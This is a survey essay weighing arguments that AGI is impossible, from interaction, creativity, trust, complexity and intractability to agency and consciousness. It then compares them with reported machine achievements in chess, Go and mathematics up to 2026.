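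Weerawarana and Braun describe transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, as approximations of these infinite machines. They also propose the Universal State Machine as a practical blueprint for AGI. But a transformer produces each word in finitely many steps on a digital computer, so whatever it can do with language is computable. If language required infinitely many steps, their practical machine couldn't produce it either. Motor control seems no more promising as an example of a non-computable ability. A person can catch a ball in about a second, and a neuron rarely sends more than a few hundred signals in that time.

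A better-known claim, made by the computer scientist Peter Wegner in 1997 and later developed with Dina Goldin, is that interaction is more powerful than anything Turing machines can do. A textbook Turing machine gets its whole input at the start, works on it alone, and stops, whereas someone driving home keeps getting new input from other cars, pedestrians and gusts of wind, and some of that input depends on what the driver does. *Turing or Cantor* (Eberbach, 2026) still lists interaction as one of three sources of super-Turing power, along with evolution and infinity.

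Wegner and Goldin were right that the textbook definition doesn't describe driving. But at every moment a driver has received only a finite amount of information, and their next action depends on that information and their memory. If a computable rule connects the driver's past inputs with their next action, a Turing machine that keeps its tape between inputs can follow that rule. It has the same kind of program as a textbook Turing machine, but runs it repeatedly.

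Interaction could produce a non-computable result if the environment supplied something non-computable. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007) observe in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* that models of hypercomputation generally rely either on oracles, sometimes disguised ones, or on infinite computation in a finite time. In interactive models, the environment can serve as the oracle. Any extra power then comes from the environment, so a robot driving on the same road would have access to it too.

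### Whether an algorithm can produce something new

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Mappouras and Rossides (2025) present a similar claim as a theorem in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*. They define AGI as the ability to be creative and innovate in some field in a way that unlocks previously unknown functional capabilities in that field. They then argue that no algorithm can demonstrate functional capabilities that it did not already contain. They conclude that AI systems can combine and rearrange existing capabilities but can't be truly creative in any field, including science, art and sport.

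The theorem depends on what it means for a capability to be already present. Consider a short program that writes out every possible program in order and alternates between running them. Eventually it runs a program that sorts lists, one that plays chess, and one for every other computable skill, including skills nobody has thought of yet. If all these skills were present in the short program from the start, then a few lines of code already contain every computable human ability, and "present" excludes almost nothing. If they weren't, the program demonstrates new capabilities and the theorem is false. The program would be too slow to be useful, but the theorem is about what algorithms can do at all.

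People don't clearly pass the test either. Johannes Gutenberg's printing press combined a screw press, metal type and oil-based ink, and every new mathematical proof is an arrangement of familiar symbols. If combinations don't count as new, it is hard to name a human invention that does. If a capability counts as already present whenever fixed laws lead to it from a system's starting state and later experiences, a person's inventions may have been present in the same sense since infancy. Turing made a similar point in 1950 in response to Lovelace's objection, asking who could be certain that their original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

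Mappouras and Rossides discuss what their result means for the origins of human intelligence, and they could answer that human creativity has a source outside any algorithm. But they would need to show that humans have this non-computable ability, and a theorem about algorithms can't show that. They also define general intelligence much more strictly than usual. A good nurse or electrician may never unlock a new capability in their field, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

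### A question that a trusted machine cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a result that is easy to mistake for a proof that people surpass AI. They consider systems that either answer a question or say "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
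- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version, a system *A* is used to determine whether programs eventually stop. It always finishes and always gives the same answer for the same input. We write a program *G* that runs *A* to check whether *G* itself stops. If *A*'s answer is that *G* stops, *G* loops forever. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* stops at once.

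If *A* answered that *G* stops, it would be wrong, so an accurate *A* never gives this answer. *G* therefore stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can use this reasoning as a short proof that *G* stops, but *A* can't give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that answer at random or might never finish, to planning problems, and to checking whether a program ever does something harmful. They also show that a system that always finishes, and whose stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones, must abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99.

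This is correct, but *A* could also derive every step of the argument if given the assumption that it is accurate. It still couldn't output the conclusion, because doing so would make *G* loop. The same construction works on people. Suppose a program prompts Alice, who never makes a mistake, to say whether it will stop. If she types "yes", it loops forever, and otherwise it stops after a minute. Alice can't correctly type "yes", so the program stops. Bob, who trusts her, can correctly say that it will stop, so by the definition above Alice does not reason at human level.

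Panigrahy and Sharan claim a gap between people and AI systems that are both accurate and trusted. They write that they do not aim to show a separation "between any AI system and human reasoning", and they distinguish their work from that of Lucas and Penrose on this ground. They acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could solve a vast number of other problems, and that an improved version could solve *G*, though it would face a new program of the same kind.

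One of their results concerns time instead of computability. Suppose a program asks *A* whether the program will still be running after *T* steps, and stops immediately if *A* says yes. An accurate *A* can't say yes until almost *T* steps have passed, because an earlier yes would stop the program within the limit and make the answer wrong. A person who trusts *A* can see straight away that the program will not stop within *T* steps, even if *T* steps would take a million years. But a second AI system that trusted *A* could use the same shortcut, because it depends on trusting *A* without being *A*.

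## 2022 to 2026: objections to AGI that do not need a non-computable ability

Someone can accept that every human ability is computable and still think that AGI will never arrive, because we may never be able to find the right program, train a neural network to do the same job, or get the resources to run either one. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor on this gap between principle and practice: "possible in principle bakes no bread".

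In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and two colleagues proved that a neural network with a single layer of neurons between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, given enough neurons. If human behaviour is such a function, some network closely approximates it. But as Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the theorem doesn't show that training on a finite set of examples will find the right connection strengths. They also doubt that human behaviour is a fixed function.

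### Landgrebe and Smith's modelling argument

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith published a book in 2022, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in which they argued that AGI is mathematically impossible. They restated the argument in October 2026. It goes roughly like this:

1. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
2. To match human intelligence, a computer would need an adequate model of the system that produces it, which is the whole human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
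3. That system is complex, and mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So nobody will ever have the model, and no computer will match human intelligence.

They call a system complex when energy keeps flowing in and out, its parts change as they affect one another, the same event has different effects in different contexts, and no fixed list of variables covers all the states the system might get into. A clock is complicated but not complex in this sense, because explicit equations capture what it does.

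Landgrebe and Smith's claim is about which models people can obtain, not about computers being too slow. They describe themselves as strict materialists, so they don't think that minds involve anything non-physical.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The formal part of their argument uses ergodicity, a concept from probability theory. The concept applies to systems that move from state to state by a rule that leaves the probability of every set of states unchanged. Such a system is ergodic if its states can't be divided into two regions, each with a probability above 0, that the system never crosses between. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system the average over one long run almost always equals the average over all possible states.

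A fair die is ergodic. One die rolled a million times and a million dice rolled once both average about 3.5. But if a mint stamps half its coins with two heads and the other half with two tails, half of all tosses across many coins land heads, while any one coin always lands the same way. This process is non-ergodic, and someone who tossed only one of the coins would get a badly wrong idea of the rest.

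Landgrebe and Smith take a subtler example from Ole Peters's work on economics. A player tosses a fair coin in each round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had, whichever comes first. That is a loss of about 5 per cent a round, because √0.9 ≈ 0.949. For players who start with $100, the two figures soon move apart:

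| Rounds | Average over all players | A player with equally many heads and tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14 per cent of players have more than they started with, and a few very lucky ones pull the average up.

A machine-learning system learns by reducing its errors on a set of examples. Low error on those examples reliably predicts later performance only if the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so later cases will always come from a different distribution, and good results in training don't guarantee good performance on them.

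The gamble is still easy to model. A coin and two numbers describe it completely, and anyone who watches one player for a few rounds can read off both numbers. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this example doesn't generalise to complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity must put those systems beyond modelling. Non-ergodicity also doesn't imply that the distribution will change. The mint's coins are non-ergodic, yet a large sample of them gives an accurate picture of their distribution, which stays accurate as long as the mint works in the same way. Systems trained on the writings of millions of people likewise have a large sample of people to learn from.

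A system with no guarantee of success may still succeed. People also meet situations unlike any in their past, with no statistical guarantee that they will cope. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. Since they think the brain is wholly physical, they must accept that one physical mechanism has this ability. Their case therefore depends on the claim that nobody could build another mechanism that has it.

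### Three points against the argument from physics

Supporters of AGI often reply that the brain is a finite physical system and that, by Deutsch's principle, a universal computer can simulate any such system. Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections to this argument.

They first object that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and add that modern physics gives us only very incomplete models of nature outside artificial or idealised settings. The principle is unproved, but AGI doesn't depend on all of it.

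Landgrebe and Smith next argue that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, this would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them, and nobody could measure all that. They concede that they do not claim that "a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known", only that people can't obtain the equations and the measurements. Their argument is therefore compatible with the premise that every human ability is computable. Elsewhere in the paper they call processes that nobody can model "not computable", but they are not using the term in Turing's sense.

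Any two people differ in the positions of nearly all their particles, and both are intelligent, so intelligence can't depend on one exact arrangement of particles. The figure of 10²⁶ particles would matter only if an engineer had to copy a particular brain.

Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. This seems true, but it doesn't seem to rule out AGI, because a competent person can't predict one either. If a simulation of that person received the same kind of information through cameras and microphones, it would respond about as well as the person does.

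### Whether AGI needs a perfect model

William Rapaport, who teaches at the same university as Smith, concludes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that the book's argument shows a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith say that they mean impossibility in the strict sense in which no program can solve the halting problem, but they offer no proof of that kind. They argue that no *known* method can model a complex system well enough. Their own wording often shows this, as when they write that nobody can model the central nervous system "using any existing form of mathematics".

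They considered whether mathematicians might invent a new form of mathematics. They answered that doing so would require a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that leaders in the field, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, had ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

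The closest thing to a logical argument that Rapaport finds is their statement that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". He reads this as a claim about computation time, but it sounds more like a description of chaos. Chaos rules out exact long-range forecasts of a brain, but not AGI.

Rapaport also disputes the step from "nobody can copy the brain" to "nobody can build AGI", which seems to me the stronger half of his reply. A machine can get the same results as a person by different steps. Human-level intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has. Steam engines and computers are also too complex to model completely by their account, yet people build both.

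A complete model might even be a handicap. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that thinking and computation both work because they leave out most of the world, since anything that took in every detail would be too overwhelmed to act. Rapaport also gives the example of a hot-air balloon pilot, who doesn't need to know what each atom of the gas is doing.

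None of this shows that a good enough model is within reach. Rapaport himself thought researchers would have to combine statistical learning with other methods, such as explicit reasoning about common sense. He compared Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people can't get to the moon because no ladder is long enough. That comparison supports his side only if someone has another method that would work.

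### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to give a mathematical proof, which Landgrebe and Smith lack. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that building a system with human-like behaviour by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation *s*, coded as a string of *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. For each situation, some set *B*ₛ of the possible behaviours *B* counts as human-like. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

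Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour blindly. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like in every situation, blind choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and her program has to beat that by ε(*n*). This extra amount can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Her method only has to find such a program occasionally. Her examples contain no errors, she may use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

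Even so, the "Ingenia theorem" states that she has no tractable method. The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem we get samples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. We have to find out which. The proof then runs as follows:

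1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method.
2. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give the method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the best one will very probably beat guessing. If no program of that size can beat guessing, it won't.
5. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts an earlier result that nobody can.

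That earlier result is a 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP. The test in the proof uses random samples and can occasionally be wrong, so the contradiction needs the assumption that no fast method, even a randomised one with a small chance of error, solves all of NP. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. It would imply that P and NP are different, which is the most famous unproved conjecture in computer science.

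Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that the systems companies produce in the meantime are decoys. They say present systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's very low standard.

That last claim is hard to believe. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces. English carries about one bit of information per letter, so roughly 10³⁰ of these strings are sensible English, and a random string makes sense about once in 10¹¹³ tries. A chatbot's replies nearly always make sense and usually fit the question too. The theorem describes what happens as situations become longer without limit, so no finite test can refute it, but it also doesn't give a length at which chatbots have to start failing.

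### Which data the proof is about

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the main flaw in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce Dr. Ingenia's problem with examples that come from human behaviour, but in the proof the examples can come from any source that a fast program can sample. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, but not that every fast method fails on human behaviour.

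If the proof worked, it would work equally well for other tasks. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those pictures, but a neural network did so in 2012. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits, so a small *n* does not explain the network's success. Guerzhoy notes that the same argument would apply even to telling dark pictures from bright ones.

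Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignores its data and always prints that program would be extremely fast and would succeed on human behaviour every time, though it would fail on almost everything else. Nobody knows which program to print, but that is one particular fact, and a theorem about learning from every possible source can't measure how hard it is to find out.

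According to Guerzhoy, repairing the proof would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and a demonstration that this behaviour is hard to learn. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, for instance, and what people see has the regularities of natural images. Learning methods favour some patterns over others, and these built-in preferences can suit the structure of the data, as the 2012 network's preferences suited photographs.

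A more promising way to repair the argument would be to point out that people can follow algorithms whose results are practically impossible to learn from examples, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. But people usually do this on paper, and the written intermediate steps make learning easier. The algorithm is also often written down in the training data. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result.

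Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. It may be intractable, but the theorem doesn't settle the question.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis has to do with it

In October 2026 OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP, takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. This doesn't refute the Ingenia theorem's weaker assumption that no method solves every NP problem in time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. A method can take less than exponential time and still exceed every such limit, and P versus NP remains open.

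It does make the practical conclusion less secure. Van Rooij and colleagues write of astronomical resources, but a problem can be technically intractable without needing them at the sizes people care about. At a size of 1,000, a method that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10³⁰¹ of them, far too many for any computer. A method that takes 2^√*n* steps also grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, but at that size it needs only about 3 billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. It would not need 10³⁰¹ steps until the size reached a million. Nobody has found a method of the second kind for Dr. Ingenia's problem, but NP-hardness alone doesn't rule one out.

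### Evolution and children

Any argument that human-like intelligence is infeasible to produce also has to account for the fact that evolution produced it and that it develops again in every child. A child learns to talk, reason and get on with other people within a few years, from far less language than a chatbot is trained on.

Van Rooij and colleagues recommend that when a theory implies that people carry out an intractable task, cognitive scientists should look for the smallest change that makes the task tractable. The same rule seems to apply to their own model of learning. Children acquire human behaviour from experience, so if the model implies that nobody can feasibly do this, it probably leaves out something that makes the task easier.

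One candidate is what children are born with. Evolution has given them brains suited to the world they will live in, so they don't have to be ready to learn from every possible source of data. This is reasonable, but engineers can also start from a design suited to the task, and the theorem was supposed to cover every method.

It only moves the question back to evolution, which had an enormous amount of time but nothing like 10³⁰¹ trials. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution didn't have to match a given pattern of behaviour. It kept whatever survived, and intelligent animals happened to be among the results. I think this is the best reply open to them, but it also gives AGI a way to avoid their objection, because an engineer can reward a system for solving problems without requiring it to behave like a human.

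The search might still cost more than anyone can pay. Evolution shows that a large enough process can find general intelligence, but it doesn't show that a company could fund one. Neither the Ingenia theorem nor the modelling argument gives an estimate of the cost.

### Whether a program can have goals of its own

Another group of objections comes from biology. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) points to three differences between organisms and algorithms, and argues that general intelligence requires agency, which a purely algorithmic system can't have.

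Organisms make themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A cell constantly rebuilds its own proteins and membranes, and so it has a goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from a programmer. Organisms are also embodied in a way that computers aren't, because engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware. Finally, organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and it isn't clear what the problem is, while an algorithm operates in a "small world" of well-defined data.

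Jaeger lists seven parts of general intelligence. He thinks reasoning, problem solving and some learning can be formalised, but the other four can't: common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He accepts that algorithms may outperform people at specific tasks, and predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory.

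Part of Jaeger's argument is about where goals come from, which doesn't limit what a system can do. An accountant whose employer sets all the goals is no worse at accounting as a result. Someone could program a robot to keep itself charged and in good repair. Jaeger would answer that this goal came from outside, and he'd be right, but the robot would still maintain itself. If general intelligence by definition includes goals that no one else supplied, perhaps no program has it. That would not affect AGI in the sense of a machine that does what people can do.

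The claims about ambiguity and common sense do predict that machines will fail at something. Jaeger writes that there are "no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct". This is false if it means that a program can't explain a pun, since chatbots regularly do so. It could instead mean that a program doesn't grasp a pun as we do, even when it explains it perfectly, but then it is no longer a claim about ability.

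Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, distinguish behaviour from understanding. They argue that nothing matters to a system unless it has a metabolism and can die, and they call a robot without a metabolism a "tin-can" robot, however good its sensors. They describe an imaginary zombie mouse that looks for food and avoids predators exactly as a real mouse does but has no inner life. They write that its behaviour is real, but in their view it has no agency or understanding.

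Bishop and Nasuto also cite a mobile robot that Nasuto and others built, controlled by a culture of living rat neurons. The robot showed no sign of agency, which they take as evidence that living tissue isn't enough for agency without the metabolism of a whole organism. This is weak evidence, because a small dish of disconnected neurons might show no sign of agency on almost any theory.

### Ability without experience

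The best-known argument of this kind is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He accepted that machines could think, since he regarded brains as machines, but he thought a machine would need the brain's causal powers, not just a program.

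In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle assumes that the rulebook, which stands for a program, can be used to answer the questions correctly. So even if his argument succeeds, it does not show that a machine cannot match human performance.

The distinction came up again in May 2026, when the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that long conversations with Anthropic's Claude had convinced him it was conscious. According to Bishop and Nasuto, the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that Dawkins was confusing intelligence with consciousness, and that fluent language is no longer a reliable sign of inner experience because AI systems can produce it in other ways. Someone who takes Seth's view can think that chatbots are very capable but not conscious.

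Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, offer a useful way to sort these arguments. They classify 14 objections to conscious digital machines by level, and the levels also separate the objections that threaten AGI from those that don't:

| Level | What the machine is supposed to lack | Examples | Could it still match human performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
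| Input and output | The right responses | Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem | No |
| Algorithm | The right way of arriving at them | Analogue processing, physical timing | Yes |
| Physical make-up | The right material or causal structure | Living tissue, electromagnetic fields | Yes |

The last column is an inference from Campero and colleagues' levels, since their own subject is consciousness. One theory at the third level, integrated information theory, implies that a system can perform like a conscious one without being conscious. According to this theory, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, and a network in which signals only travel forwards is not conscious. Campero and colleagues explain that such a network can produce any pattern of inputs and outputs that a conscious system can.

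Campero and colleagues also grade objections by strength. The weakest leave digital consciousness possible, the middle grade makes it unlikely in practice, and the strongest rule it out. They read Landgrebe and Smith as claiming that the mind depends on chaotic processes that no digital computer can reproduce, and they place this objection at the first level with the strongest grade. The middle grade seems to fit better after the October 2026 admission that such processes may be computable once known. Campero and colleagues already give that grade to the claim that consciousness takes too much computation to be practical.

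An objection about experience could become one about ability if consciousness has a function in people that nothing else could perform. Penrose thinks it does, and Bishop and Nasuto allow that consciousness may affect what happens in the brain. But Bishop and Nasuto would then need to name something that conscious creatures can do and an unconscious machine can't, and their zombie mouse can do everything a mouse does.

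## Abilities once said to be beyond machines, as they stand in 2026

Many claims about what machines will never do are now old enough to check. When a digital computer does one of these things, we can conclude without a theory of the mind that the performance is computable, because a Turing machine could run the same program and get the same result.

The evidence that human abilities are computable therefore grows one example at a time. Each example covers only what was tested and, if a person helped, only the part the machine did.

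### Turing's list

In his 1950 paper, Turing listed things that people said no machine could do, including having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, learning from experience, using words properly, making someone fall in love with it, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noted that people seldom gave reasons for these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes. He wrote that saying a machine can't have much diversity of behaviour is just saying that it can't have much storage, and that until shortly before 1950 even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare.

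Software now does several of the things on the list. Chatbots use words properly by most standards, they make mistakes, and some users have fallen in love with them. Neural networks get their abilities by learning from examples, which is one kind of learning from experience. But enjoying strawberries is itself an experience, and nothing a machine does could settle whether it has that experience.

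### Chess, Go and intuition

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus distinguished "counting out", or checking possible chess moves one by one, from "zeroing in", or seeing at once which part of the board matters. He argued that programs could only count out, and reported that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one of them. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

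Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of possible moves, so Dreyfus could still say that no machine played as people do. That became harder to say in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on human games and then on games against itself, to pick out a few promising moves to search further. This does the job that Dreyfus gave to intuition, though it may not feel like anything to the machine.

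Neither chess nor Go could have required a non-computable ability. Every chess game must eventually end under the rules, so a machine with unlimited time could examine every line of play to the end and never make a bad move. The same is true of Go if the rules forbid repeating a position. The doubt was always about computing resources. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus allowed that a computer might in principle calculate the physics of a brain, but thought the calculation would be far too large to carry out.

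Go also shows that a strong winning record does not rule out serious weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any person. It revealed that KataGo often fails to detect when a large ring of its own stones is about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo's earlier results had not revealed the weakness because nobody had played that way against it.

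### A chess position that was meant to need understanding

Penrose used chess to illustrate his claim about understanding. *Shadows of the Mind* includes a position by William Hartston and David Norwood in which White can draw by keeping a wall of pawns intact. The computer Deep Thought captured a rook instead, which opened the wall and lost the game.

In 2017 the new Penrose Institute published a similar position as a public test. White has a king and four pawns against Black's king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The institute expected chess programs to judge that Black was winning, whereas a person could see that White can draw. Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind locked pawns, so only the bishops can move, and all three are on dark squares. White can draw by not capturing the rooks and by moving the king only between light squares, where no bishop can attack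 it.

Engines tended to score the position heavily in Black's favour, because they gave great weight to Black's extra pieces and the draw lay beyond the moves they searched. But an engine playing White can still draw while scoring its own position as lost. Capturing a rook frees Black's pieces and loses quickly enough for the engine's search to find the loss, so it moves the king instead. After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw.

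A program can also prove the draw. The king has 32 light squares available, and three bishops can be placed on the 32 dark squares in 4,960 ways, so there are at most about 159,000 arrangements. A computer can check them all almost instantly. The position shows a weakness in how engines evaluate blocked positions, but it gives no reason to think that seeing the draw takes a non-computable ability.

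### Mathematics before 2026

Lucas and Penrose argued that human mathematicians can do something no machine can, so evidence from mathematics matters more than evidence from games, but until recently there wasn't much of it. Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, wrote that language models "struggle even in doing basic arithmetic", though they could already win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought mathematicians were "still quite far" from a system that could find new problems, prove the results and judge their significance.

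The most systematic test at the time used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that writes and improves programs. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short for the other 8. Yang-Hui He pointed out that these problems asked for bounds or numerical counterexamples, which suit computer search.

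### Four results from 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and some grids give slightly more. Erdős conjectured that, for any exponent greater than 1, the number of pairs is always less than *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

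The next result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's September report *Why would you ruin your career?* The prize problem requires any such force to be smooth, Quanta Magazine explains, whereas mathematicians had sometimes used less well-behaved forces to make fluids behave oddly.

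People had done much of the groundwork. The Matemáticas y sus fronteras blog post *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) calls Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa the two great protagonists of the story. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations about the proof's origins. If Buckmaster is right, the agents contributed less to the discovery than it seemed, though they still produced a complete proof.

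The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If true, it would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In August 2026 an Anthropic staff member asked Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed, but it improved a bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

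On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in the proof checker Lean. His announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes how they divided the work. Alpöge came up with the plan, which was to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right analogous case. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

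The proof was certified correct within a day of its release, long before anyone could have read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Yet one expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee that hardly any human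 player would have considered.

The fourth result is about linear operators, which are rules for transforming a space. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers as coordinates, every operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. An infinite-dimensional Hilbert space still has lengths and angles, and mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every bounded operator on such a space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero subspace and the whole space.

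A five-page paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December shows that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model found the argument on 14 November. The model built an operator as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Nine days earlier, it had read a construction from OpenAI's October result on a more modest problem, but it joined the pieces differently. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and helped Claude improve the writing.

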